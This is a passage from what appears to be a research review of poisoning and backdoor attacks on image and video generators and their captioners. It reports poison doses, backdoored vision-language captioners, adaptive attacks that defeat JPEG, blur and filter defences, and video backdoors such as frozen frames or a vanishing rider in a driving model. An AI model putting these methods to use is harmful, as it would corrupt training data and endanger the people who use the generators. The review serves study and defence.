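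| Captioner | Success on LAION-Aesthetic | Success on Photo Concept Bucket |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73% | 89% |
| BLIP-3 | 71% | 93% |
| CogVLM | 72% | 91% |

They suggest that LAION-Aesthetic was harder because many of its pictures show one object on a plain background, which leaves less detail to hide the changes in. The wording of the captioner's instruction made almost no difference, whether it asked for twenty words or the most detailed caption possible. The false captions were also about as long as ordinary ones, so their length would not reveal them.

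In a mixed dataset like Stable Diffusion 3's, a misled captioner supplies only half of the captions. The web caption may still say "statue", in which case half of the training on that picture uses a correct caption. Web captions therefore offer some protection against misled captioners, just as machine-written captions do against false web captions. A developer could also look for pictures whose two captions disagree, but this might flag a lot of good data because web captions often don't describe the picture.

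### The effect on FLUX and on U-Net models

To test whether the false captions would poison a generator, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned three finished models on 12,500 pictures each. These included 125 poisoned pictures for each of 25 concepts, all of which had misled CogVLM. The poisoning was meant to make a prompt for a cow, for example, produce sunflowers. For comparison, they repeated the training with unaltered versions of the same pictures and attached the false captions by hand.

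They trained every model for 5,000 steps at the same learning rate, but used smaller batches for larger models. The number of passes in the table follows from these batch sizes.

| Model | Image network | Passes through the data | Success with misled captioner | Success with false captions added by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | U-Net, 860 million parameters | 102 | 95% | 85% |
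| SDXL | U-Net, 2.6 billion | 51 | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | Transformer, 12 billion | 26 | 99% | 100% |

FLUX was at least as easy to poison as the older models, although it was trained on each poisoned picture only a quarter as often as Stable Diffusion 2.1. This is the clearest evidence so far that plain mislabelled pairs work on a large transformer with rectified flow. Dai and colleagues had found mixed results with ten such pairs on FLUX.1.

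The figures can't be used to rank the three models, however. Each success rate is based on about 250 pictures, so the difference between 99% and 100% is two or three pictures. A CLIP classifier counted any picture that did not show the requested concept as a success, including broken pictures. By the same test, 9% of pictures from a clean copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 did not show the requested concept. But example pictures from SDXL often showed the attacker's subject.

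The poison also made up a quarter of the training set, because the researchers attacked 25 concepts at once. If the clean pictures were spread evenly over the 100 most common concepts, each concept would have had about 94 correct examples and 125 false ones. At that dose all three models are close to the maximum score, so a difference in resistance would be hard to see.

The researchers tested smaller doses only on Stable Diffusion 2.1:

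| Poisoned pictures per concept | Share of the 12,500 pictures | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9% |
| 25 | 0.2% | 58% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 82% |
| 75 | 0.6% | 87% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 89% |
| 125 | 1% | 95% |

These counts include only pictures that misled the captioner. At the success rates above, an attacker would need to plant about 140 to 175 pictures to get 125 false captions. Someone should repeat this test on FLUX, since we would learn much more about the transformer from the curve at 25 or 50 pictures than from another result near 100%.

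They also trained one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, which took ten days on one GPU. With 500 poisoned pictures for each of 25 concepts, or 0.1% of the data per concept, the attack succeeded 97% of the time. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was trained on a dataset 2,000 times larger, and there was no equivalent run with a transformer.

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the altered pictures worked better in all six combinations of dataset and captioner than unaltered ones with the same kind of false caption. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues think that the altered pixels cause larger errors during training and therefore larger changes to the weights. The advantage was one point on SDXL and disappeared on FLUX, perhaps because there was no room left to improve.

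The captions in these experiments had at most about twenty words. The researchers showed that long captions can be made false too, but did not train a generator on them. In a hundred-word caption, "cow" is a small part of the text, so the false link may take more examples to form.

### Defences against misled captions

A developer can alter each picture before the captioner sees it, then train on the untouched original with the resulting caption. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues tried JPEG compression, blurring and added noise, using CogVLM, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the four pairs of concepts that had been easiest to attack. They then repeated the test with pictures designed to withstand JPEG compression:

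| Treatment before captioning | False captions, basic attack | Poisoning success, basic attack | False captions, adapted attack | Poisoning success, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 4% | 89% | 94% |
| Blurring | 11% | 9% | 42% | 76% |
| Added noise | 26% | 58% | 63% | 86% |

JPEG compression stopped the basic attack completely, but failed once the attacker adapted to it. Blurring worked best against the adapted attack, but three quarters of the generated pictures still showed the wrong thing.

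The other option is to filter the finished pairs. The researchers set each filter to throw out 5% of the good data. A check of image quality caught 6% of the poison, a check of caption quality caught 1%, and a search for pairs with unusually large training errors caught 45%. The filter that compares each picture with its caption caught all of it, but only 6% after the attackers adapted their pictures to that filter as well.

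Diffusion purification, a defence that needs much more computation, adds noise to each picture and has a diffusion model restore it. Even against the adapted attack, it reduced false captions to 1.7%. But it damaged the clean pictures and worsened the captions so much that a normal quality filter would have thrown out more than a quarter of the dataset. Purifying 50,000 pictures took over 26 days on one GPU. At that speed, a billion pictures would take about 1,400 years.

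Using several captioners gave some protection. For its SANA model, Nvidia has several captioners describe each picture and picks one caption at random, favouring those that fit the picture better. The researchers copied this method with their three captioners. When the choice was as random as the method allows, 38% of the poisoned pictures received a false caption and 60% of the generated pictures were wrong. When the best-fitting caption was always chosen, the figures were 99% and 84%, because the attackers had made the false caption appear to fit.

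All of this assumes that the attacker knows which captioner the developer will use. Pictures made for one captioner fooled another less than 1% of the time. A stronger version of the attack, designed against eight image encoders at once, fooled LLaVA 73% of the time, BLIP-3 81% and CogVLM 19%. It also fooled Microsoft's commercial captioning service 42% of the time and Google's 45%. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the image-caption pairs that worked gave poisoning success rates of 82% and 73%. The researchers reported the attack to both companies, and Microsoft replied that it had no security impact.

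Keeping the captioner secret is therefore a partial defence, but most documented developers have named theirs. An attacker still has to guess which captioner the next model's developer will use, because changing images now doesn't affect a dataset that has already been captioned.

### Backdoored captioners

An attacker could also tamper with the captioner before a developer downloads it. In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (August 2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues planted backdoors in three vision-language models through their fine-tuning data. Earlier backdoors of this kind tied a fixed trigger to a fixed caption, but theirs teaches the model to describe whatever small second picture sits in one corner and ignore the rest of the image. The attacker can then choose a new false caption without poisoning the model again.

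A visible inset would be easy to spot, and a clean model describes it 43% of the time anyway, so the researchers also made faint patterns that have the same effect on the backdoored model. These worked on 86% of test pictures from the Flickr8k collection for LLaVA-1.6, 78% for Qwen3-VL and 82% for MiniGPT-v2, while a clean model responded to them less than 2% of the time. A caption counted as a success if its meaning was close enough to the attacker's chosen one. Older attacks adapted for comparison scored 0% to 50% on captions that were not part of the poisoning.

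The backdoored LLaVA model scored 60.45 on a standard test of questions about images, and a clean one scored 60.18, so ordinary testing would not reveal the backdoor. Shrinking or flipping the images stopped a conventional backdoor completely, but this one still worked more than 85% of the time.

Filtering the captioner's own training data may not help much either. *CBV* (2026) describes backdoor attacks on four vision-language models. The poisoned pictures have correct captions, and the attacks still work about as often as attacks that use false captions.

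Neither study trained an image generator on the resulting captions. The results of Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that training on them would poison the generator, because a false caption has the same effect whatever produced it. A backdoored captioner would help the attacker in one way, because the faint patterns don't depend on the developer leaving a weakness in a clean model. But the attacker must persuade developers to adopt the tampered model, and a developer who downloads CogVLM or LLaVA from its original publisher would avoid it.

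### Do longer captions weaken the sparsity argument?

Nightshade works with few poisoned pictures because most words occur in few captions, which its developers call concept sparsity. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) presents a large recaptioned dataset in which the machine-written captions average 106 words, compared with 19 for the originals. A web caption for a street scene might name only the city, while a machine-written one would also list the cars, the trees and a dog on the pavement. More captions would then mention dogs, so an attacker targeting that word would have to outweigh more correct examples.

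No source here counts the pictures per concept before and after recaptioning, but *From Pixels to Prose* reports noun counts that suggest recaptioning has a large effect. ALLaVA, a dataset captioned by GPT-4V, has 23.32 million nouns for 680,000 pictures, or about 34 per picture. Another dataset, SAM-LLaVA, has about 29. Both figures exceed the total length of an average web caption in the comparison above.

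The effect probably differs a lot between concepts. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) counts how many training pictures a model needs before it can imitate a person or style, and assumes that a picture contains a concept only if the caption mentions it. To support this assumption for celebrities, the paper counts faces in 100,000 random LAION pictures. Each of the ten most popular celebrities appeared in at most 51 pictures whose captions didn't name them. That is a tiny share of all the pictures, but it can be nearly all the pictures of one person, as with Abraham Lincoln, who appeared in 52 and was named in only one caption. The paper notes that the assumption would fail for things so common that people don't mention them, such as phones, shoes and trees.

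Recaptioning should therefore add many examples for everyday objects. For named people, the effect depends on whether the captioner recognises the face. If it does, recaptioning could add many examples for someone like Lincoln. If it instead writes "a man in a dark suit" where the web caption gave a name, it removes one. This suggests that longer captions make common words harder to poison, while names could become harder or easier.

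If the number of poisoned pictures has to grow in proportion to the number of correct ones, as in Nightshade's training from scratch, a word that appears in five times as many captions would need about five times as many poisoned pictures. This is an upper estimate, because a street scene with a dog in the background probably does less to reinforce the correct meaning of "dog" than a portrait of a dog.

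### What developers say they filtered out

Esser and colleagues describe three filters for Stable Diffusion 3's training data. Detection models removed sexually explicit pictures, a scoring system removed pictures rated as unattractive, and a clustering method removed near-copies, including pictures with much the same content. Esser and colleagues do not mention a filter for hateful symbols or violence.

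The filter for explicit pictures removes most of those that a data contributor plants, and it leaves the model with fewer examples from which to learn such content. Neither problem affects an attacker with a harmless target, such as a cat in place of a dog, or someone who fine-tunes the finished model. The filter for near-copies should also weaken attacks that repeat one image many times. It would probably remove most close variants of a single meme, like those that Wu, Yu and colleagues used on Stable Diffusion v2. Hateful memes that differ more from each other are more likely to get through, since the detectors look for sexual content.

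### Unsafe output from newer models

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, found that the share of unsafe pictures rose over successive generations of open models, although filtering might be expected to lower it. The models were released from 2022 to 2026 and ranged from Stable Diffusion 1.5 through FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image to FLUX.2. They gave each model the same kind of prompts and had a classifier judge the pictures for nine categories, including hate, violence, nudity and self-harm. Nudity stayed fairly level while self-harm increased substantially.

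Newer models follow prompts more closely and draw more realistically, including when the prompt is unsafe, so the increase doesn't mean that developers have become careless. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that filters aimed at sexual content may explain why nudity rose less than other categories. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX and provided some of the computing for the study. Nine tenths of the prompts were attempts to get unsafe pictures, so the rates describe how models respond to people who want such material.

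These models differ in too many ways to reveal the effect of the training data, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained the same rectified flow transformer, with 1.2 billion parameters, on sets of pictures that differed in how many the classifier had flagged as unsafe:

| Training pictures | Flagged as unsafe | Unsafe output, all prompts | Unsafe output, harmless prompts |
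|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% | 1.5% |

More unsafe training pictures led to more unsafe output, but only when the prompts asked for it. With harmless prompts, the rate of unsafe output stayed near 1% throughout, which the researchers regard as classifier error. Unsafe training pictures are thus a different problem from poison. They let the model draw unsafe images, but the model would also have to learn a false link between those images and an ordinary word before someone who asks for a cat would see one.

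The first and last rows also suggest that filtering alone is not enough. With no flagged pictures in the training data, 16.6% of the output was still unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues attribute much of this to the text encoder, since replacing it with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to ignore unsafe concepts, lowered the figure to 9.6%. Missed pictures may account for some of the rest. Three other classifiers agreed with the one used for filtering on only 62% to 70% of a sample of training pictures, so a set filtered with one classifier could still contain many pictures that another would flag.

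The second and last rows contain the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, mixed into 7.94 million pictures in one case and 1 million in the other. The model trained on the smaller set produced clearly more unsafe output, and the researchers conclude that the share of unsafe pictures matters and their number does not. But their design can't fully separate share from repetition. Every run had 100,000 steps of 256 pictures, so the model saw each unsafe picture about 26 times in the smaller set and about three times in the larger. When Braun and colleagues poisoned autoregressive models, the number of training steps spent on poison mattered more than its share, which could also explain this result.

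Sexual content and nudity in the output rose consistently with the share of unsafe training pictures, while hate and self-harm showed no significant trend. Tripling the size of the model changed little, with 16.3% of output unsafe after full filtering and 19.7% without filtering.

### Why a test with explicit content needs an unpoisoned control

After this first training, Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 20,000 steps on about 3,100 attractive pictures. None of four safety classifiers flagged any of the pictures, yet unsafe output rose by 4.0 to 9.6 percentage points in every model. The model trained on fully filtered data went from 16.6% to 25.3%, and the one trained on 1.2% unsafe pictures went from 20.6% to 26.6%. This short fine-tuning therefore removed most of the benefit of filtering. The researchers think it made the models more capable and realistic in general, which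 also made their unsafe pictures more convincing.

Poisoning experiments usually include fine-tuning, which can itself raise unsafe output. Suppose someone fine-tunes the filtered model in the same way on poisoned data and measures 30% unsafe output. The poison seems to have added 13.4 percentage points compared with the original model, but only 4.7 compared with a copy fine-tuned on clean pictures.

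The control should start from the same weights and train for the same number of steps on the same clean pictures, with harmless, correctly captioned pictures in place of the poisoned ones. A second control, which uses the attacker's unsafe pictures with accurate captions, would help to explain a positive result by showing how much of the change comes from learning to draw the content and how much from the false link to a harmless word.

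Harmless prompts rarely produce nudity, so a very large rise is clearly abnormal even without a control. A small rise, such as from 1% to 3%, does need a control, because it could come from the poison, the fine-tuning or the classifier. Friedrich and colleagues report the rise after clean fine-tuning only for all prompts together, so the size of the effect on harmless prompts alone is unknown.

The classifier also has to be the same for both models, because the share of the fully filtered model's pictures rated unsafe ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four classifiers. Chance in training also matters. When the researchers trained that model five times with different random seeds, one copy averaged 14.5% unsafe output and another 19.3%, a wider gap than the one between filtered and unfiltered data in their main comparison.

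## Poisoned fine-tuning of video generators

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BadVideo*, planted the same backdoors in two text-to-video generators. LaVie extends Stable Diffusion's U-Net to video, while Open-Sora 1.2 is a transformer that uses rectified flow. The attack worked on both, though somewhat less well on Open-Sora. On two other transformers, it worked slightly better than on LaVie. Few groups have tested poisoning on video generators, and none appears to have poisoned one to produce explicit footage from harmless prompts.

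### What a prompt leaves open in a video

A prompt such as "a man loads boxes into a car" specifies very little of what a video shows. An image generator has to fill in the street, the weather and the man's clothes. A video generator also has to fill in how everything changes, such as whether a bus passes or what a screen in a shop window shows next. The same prompt leaves more to fill in for a 400-frame clip than for a 16-frame one.

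Wang and colleagues put their targets in these unspecified parts. As long as the man still loads the boxes, the video fits the prompt. Jang and colleagues' hidden logos worked in a similar way, but in a video the target can also be a change over time.

The researchers tried three kinds of target. The first spreads offensive text over several frames, as writing somewhere in the scene. The second turns an ordinary background element into an insult over the course of the video. The third makes a neutral scene frightening by the end. Moderation software that checks single frames missed much of this content.

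### The attack on LaVie and Open-Sora

The attacker in this study is a contractor hired to fine-tune a downloaded model, and the customer checks the quality of the result. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1,000 captioned clips from Panda-70M, a large public video collection. In 200 of the clips (20%), the caption contained a trigger and the video contained the target. Each model went through the set 200 times, so it trained on poisoned clips about 40,000 times, counting repeats. The text encoders stayed frozen, so the video network had to learn the link between trigger and target, unlike in attacks that tamper with an encoder.

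Wang and colleagues generated the poisoned clips with other AI models, at an estimated computing cost of $6.33 for all 200, excluding fine-tuning. The clean clips were real footage, so the models may also have learned to imitate the look of generated video in response to the trigger.

The researchers tested the backdoors by adding the trigger to 1,000 captions not used in training. A multimodal language model (the "AI judge") answered a yes/no question about whether the target appeared, and volunteers judged 100 randomly chosen videos. The AI judge also checked whether the main subject, action and setting of the prompt were still recognisable. The control for each model was a copy fine-tuned without poison.

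| Model | Target | Success, volunteers | Success, AI judge | Prompt content kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVie | None (clean fine-tuning) | 0% | 0% | 78.5% |
| LaVie | Offensive text | 92.3% | 84.3% | 74.2% |
| LaVie | Change of meaning | 91.6% | 86.5% | 72.8% |
| LaVie | Change of mood | 90.2% | 88.2% | 76.4% |
| Open-Sora 1.2 | None (clean fine-tuning) | 0% | 0% | 89.6% |
| Open-Sora 1.2 | Offensive text | 79.5% | 80.5% | 72.6% |
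| Open-Sora 1.2 | Change of meaning | 83.3% | 81.6% | 71.0% |
| Open-Sora 1.2 | Change of mood | 93.5% | 96.4% | 74.9% |

In the volunteers' ratings, offensive text succeeded 12.8 percentage points less often on Open-Sora than on LaVie, the change of meaning 8.3 points less often, and the change of mood 3.3 points more often. If each success rate is based on 100 videos, chance alone could move it by five to eight points either way, so only the gap for offensive text is clearly more than noise. In the AI judge's ratings, the gaps for text and meaning were smaller, at 3.8 and 4.9 points, and the change of mood succeeded 8.2 points more often on Open-Sora.

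Wang and colleagues stress that the prompt's content survived in more than 70% of videos for every model and target. But that share was 2.1 to 5.7 points lower than in the clean copies for LaVie, and 14.7 to 18.6 points lower for Open-Sora. Open-Sora had followed prompts better before the backdoor, which brought it down to about LaVie's level. Someone who typed the trigger would therefore be more likely to notice a problem with Open-Sora than with LaVie.

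Without the trigger, the backdoored models did well on FVD, the video counterpart of FID (lower is better). LaVie scored 394 before fine-tuning, 327 after clean fine-tuning and between 320 and 353 with a backdoor, so a customer who compared the returned model with the original would see an improvement. The corresponding scores for Open-Sora were 342, 311 and between 312 and 358.

These scores could miss some kinds of damage. In *LAVIE*, the paper that introduced the LaVie model, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning an image model on video alone soon made it forget how to combine concepts in creative prompts, such as a selfie by Van Gogh. They avoided this by training on images and video together. BadVideo's fine-tuning set contained only video, and its FVD test used captions of ordinary clips, so the test would not reveal this kind of forgetting.

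### Poison share, training time and clean data

Wang and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 5% to 30%. At 20%, the AI judge found each target in more than 80% of the triggered videos. Scores for ordinary prompts and for keeping the prompt's content stayed stable across the range. Because the dataset size was fixed, the number of poisoned clips rose with their share, so this test can't show which of the two matters. Training time also had an effect. On LaVie, success passed 70% for every target after 80 passes through the data, or about 16,000 poisoned training examples, counting repeats.

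The backdoor survived clean fine-tuning. The researchers trained backdoored models on clean clips amounting to 10% of the original set, or about 100 clips, for up to 100 passes, and the backdoor's success rate stayed above 80% for all three targets. Backdoors in Stable Diffusion also survived clean fine-tuning, but 100 clips is a small amount of clean data. Scrambling parts of the prompt did not help, because light changes left the backdoor working and heavy ones destroyed the prompt's meaning before they disabled the backdoor.

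The supplement to *BadVideo* tests two other triggers on LaVie, a Cyrillic letter that looks Latin and an ordinary phrase about camera movement. The attack's success rates, as judged by volunteers, stayed between 89.2% and 92.6%. A user who typed the phrase just to get that camera movement would set off the backdoor by accident. The test covered only LaVie, so it doesn't show how well such triggers work through the T5 encoder in Open-Sora.

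### What the comparison says about architecture

LaVie and Open-Sora differ in many ways besides the backbone and the training objective:

| | LaVie | Open-Sora 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Stable Diffusion, a U-Net | PixArt, an image transformer |
| Text encoder | CLIP | T5 |
| Training objective | Noise prediction | Rectified flow |
| Parameters | 3 billion in three networks | 1.1 billion |
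| Main training data | WebVid-10M, Vimeo25M, LAION pictures | WebVid-10M, part of Panda-70M, smaller collections |
| Sampling in BadVideo | DDIM, 50 steps | Rectified flow, 30 steps |
| Learning rate in BadVideo | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |

The gap in size is probably smaller than it looks. LaVie's 3 billion parameters include a network that adds frames and another that enlarges the picture, but BadVideo generated clips of 16 frames at 512 by 320 pixels, which LaVie's base network produces without them.

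The training data may explain part of Open-Sora's weaker result with offensive text. *Open-Sora* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's developers removed clips with a lot of written text, such as news broadcasts and advertisements, so the model may have had more to learn before it could draw the target. They also trained it on 20 million clips from Panda-70M, the source of BadVideo's fine-tuning clips, so it may already have been trained on some of the clean clips. It is hard to say whether that would help or hinder the attack.

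The two models are also more alike than the labels "convolutional" and "transformer" suggest. Both bring the text in through cross-attention, unlike Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, and both handle time by adding attention between frames to an image model. Zheng and colleagues also started Open-Sora from weights trained for noise prediction and only later switched to rectified flow. The two objectives have the same ideal solution, so there was little reason to expect the switch alone to stop a backdoor.

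The results show that an attacker who runs the fine-tuning can backdoor either design, but they are little evidence of how many planted clips it would take to backdoor each model.

### CogVideoX, Wan and HunyuanVideo

The supplement to BadVideo also covers CogVideoX-5b and the smallest version of Wan2.1, which has 1.3 billion parameters. Both are transformers, but Wan uses flow matching and CogVideoX uses diffusion. Of the four models, CogVideoX handles text most like Stable Diffusion 3, because it processes text and video tokens in one sequence.

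Volunteers found the offensive text, the change of meaning and the change of mood in 93.2%, 94.5% and 95.6% of CogVideoX's videos. For Wan the rates were 93.8%, 92.2% and 94.0%. Here are all four models, with the volunteers' ratings averaged over the three targets:

| Model | Backbone | Training objective | Average success | Largest loss of prompt content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVie | U-Net | Noise prediction | 91.4% | 5.7 points |
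| Open-Sora 1.2 | Transformer | Rectified flow | 85.4% | 18.6 points |
| CogVideoX-5b | Transformer | Diffusion | 94.4% | 2.8 points |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | Transformer | Flow matching | 93.3% | 2.4 points |

The weaker result on Open-Sora probably comes from something particular to that model or to the settings used on it. Wan is also a transformer trained with flow matching, yet the attack succeeded more often on Wan than on LaVie and disturbed the prompt's content less. This is the best evidence on video that neither a transformer nor a flow objective protects a generator from poisoning, although the four models also differ in data, size and encoder.

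Tests from 2026 add little on these models. *BADACTION*, described below, attacks a system built on the same small version of Wan. There seem to be no new poisoning tests on CogVideoX and none at all on HunyuanVideo, Tencent's video transformer. *T2VAttack* (2025) found HunyuanVideo harder to attack than other text-to-video models, but that attack changes words in the prompt of an already trained model. A model can handle altered prompts well and still learn a false association from poisoned clips, so this result is not evidence that HunyuanVideo resists poisoning.

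### How close the targets come to explicit imagery

Wang and colleagues name pornography, violence and hate symbols as possible targets but tested none of them. Their offensive text is a small graphic inside an otherwise normal scene, much like the logos that FLUX.1 learned. Their change of meaning also affects something in the background. These targets worked, so a hate symbol on a wall or a screen would probably work too, since it would take up about as much of the picture.

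Explicit imagery is further away, because it would usually involve the people the prompt asks for rather than the background. The change of mood comes closest in one respect, since it affects the whole picture, and it worked on all four models. But a video generator can already make gloomy scenes, and the attacker only has to make it produce one at the wrong time.

It is unclear whether these models can generate explicit footage at all. Zheng and colleagues describe filters for attractiveness, motion and written text, but none for explicit content. However, much of Open-Sora's data came from stock footage sites, which probably contain little of it. An attacker might therefore have to teach the content as well as the link, and BadVideo doesn't show how many clips that would take.

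### A camera movement as the trigger

Some newer video generators are interactive, producing video continuously as the user steers the camera. *BADACTION* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) uses these camera movements as a backdoor trigger. It attacks Astra, an interactive model based on Wan2.1-1.3B that generates video in chunks. Each chunk depends on the earlier ones, the user's camera movements and, optionally, a text prompt. After a fixed sequence of four camera movements, the backdoored model produces frozen frames and ignores everything the user does next.

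Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Astra on 100 clips, 37.5% of them poisoned, and tripled the weight of the poisoned examples in the training loss. They used the model saved after eight passes through the data, which included only about 300 poisoned examples, counting repeats. They counted a triggered video as frozen if its frames changed less than those of the stillest of 100 ordinary videos. By that measure the attack succeeded 91.0% of the time, and ten volunteers' judgments gave a success rate of 89.6%.

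This attack changed only the video network's self-attention layers and the modules that process camera movements, leaving the text encoder unchanged. A flow-based transformer can therefore hold a backdoor in its own weights. The earlier attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5 could not show this because it also retrained the text encoder.

A trigger word in the prompt did much worse, succeeding 29.7% of the time. But BadVideo's text triggers succeeded more than 92% of the time on the version of Wan that Astra is built from. BadVideo used 200 poisoned clips and 200 passes. Prompts also matter more to a model that takes its instructions mainly from text.

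The attack made the model much worse on ordinary inputs. FVD rose from 345.7 to 759.1, and the score for how well videos match their prompts fell from about 85% to 82.3%. Wu and colleagues say the attack preserves quality, mainly because other backdoors tested on the same model did as badly or worse, with FVD between 758 and 2,125. But a customer would compare the model with the original and see a clear decline.

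The cause of the decline is uncertain. Three triggers (a word, a camera movement and the two combined) gave almost the same FVD, between 758 and 773, which suggests that fine-tuning on 100 clips caused much of the decline. A copy fine-tuned on the same clips without poison would separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the poison, but the results don't include one.

Wu and colleagues found that the poisoned share made little difference, but they varied it only between 30% and 40%. The finding doesn't extend to the shares of 1% or less that a data contributor might manage. They also report no test of camera movements close to the trigger, which ordinary users would often make. Freezing is an easy behavior to teach, since the model only has to repeat what it has just generated. Freezing would do little harm in a game but could matter in a driving simulator.

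Existing detectors were not much help. T2IShield, built for text-to-image models, caught 50% of the triggered inputs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary ones. UFID, which also struggled with backdoors in small rectified flow models, caught 18%.

### A driving model that loses sight of a rider

*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) studies an attacker with less control, who can add poisoned clips to someone else's fine-tuning set but does not run the training. The target is VaViM, a model that predicts upcoming video frames from a few frames recorded by a car's front camera. Each poisoned clip shows an oncoming delivery rider in the first four frames, followed by the real footage of an empty road, so the model learns to predict that the rider will vanish.

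The rider was missing from all four predicted frames in 92.5% of tests when 5% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and in 86.2% when 2.5% were poisoned. A clean model also lost the rider 18.8% of the time. The dataset audit lists only 28 triggered validation clips for the 5% setting, so the percentages may rest on few cases.

The backdoor also affected similar objects. A rider in blue clothes disappeared in 34.2% of tests and a yellow bicycle in 39.9%. Shuai and colleagues take these lower rates as a sign that the backdoor is specific to the intended rider. But both are about twice the clean model's rate for the intended rider, so some of the effect probably spreads, as it did from cats to dogs in Stable Diffusion.

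VaViM generates video token by token, like the autoregressive image models that Braun and colleagues attacked, so this experiment provides no evidence about diffusion or flow objectives. But it shows that poisoned clips can change how a video model continues a scene, even when the attacker doesn't control the training settings. The poisoning also affected the software that plans the car's path. In 86.2% of triggered tests, the model erased the rider and the planner kept the car going when it should have slowed down or stopped.

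### What a planted clip would face in pretraining

All of these experiments involve fine-tuning. Open-Sora's developers published enough about their pretraining to estimate what would happen to a poisoned clip they collected by accident.

The model was trained on about 30 million clips in three stages, the last of which went through 2 million high-quality clips about twice. If BadVideo's 200 poisoned clips had been among those 2 million, the model would have trained on poisoned examples about 400 times in total, compared with 40,000 in the fine-tuning experiment. Matching that figure would take 20,000 planted clips, or 1% of the stage. This assumes that the effect depends on the total number of repetitions, as it seemed to for the autoregressive image models. The number of repetitions needed could also be far lower, since Astra learned to freeze after about 300, though with extra weight on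 the poison and a much easier target.

A trigger word would also have to survive the captioning. Zheng and colleagues used the original captions of the WebVid-10M collection in the first stage, so a planted word could have reached the model then. In the last stage, most captions came from vision-language models. PLLaVA, which they used for most sources, captioned each clip from four of its frames and would be unlikely to include an odd word that an uploader had added. The filters would also catch some poison. The low-motion filter might remove clips that freeze, like those in BADACTION, and the limit on on-screen text might remove some clips that display an offensive message.

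A poisoned image model could also introduce a backdoor into a video generator. LaVie and Open-Sora both began as image generators, and Zheng and colleagues set the new attention layers to have no effect at first, so the model kept what it had learned from images. Any backdoor in the image model would therefore still be there when video training began. LaVie's joint training on images and video seems more likely to preserve a backdoor than training on video alone, since it carried styles and characters over from the image model. Nobody appears to have tested this. A first check would take fairly little compute, because Open-Sora's developers converted their image model on eight GPUs before the main training began, and a researcher could look for the backdoor at that point.
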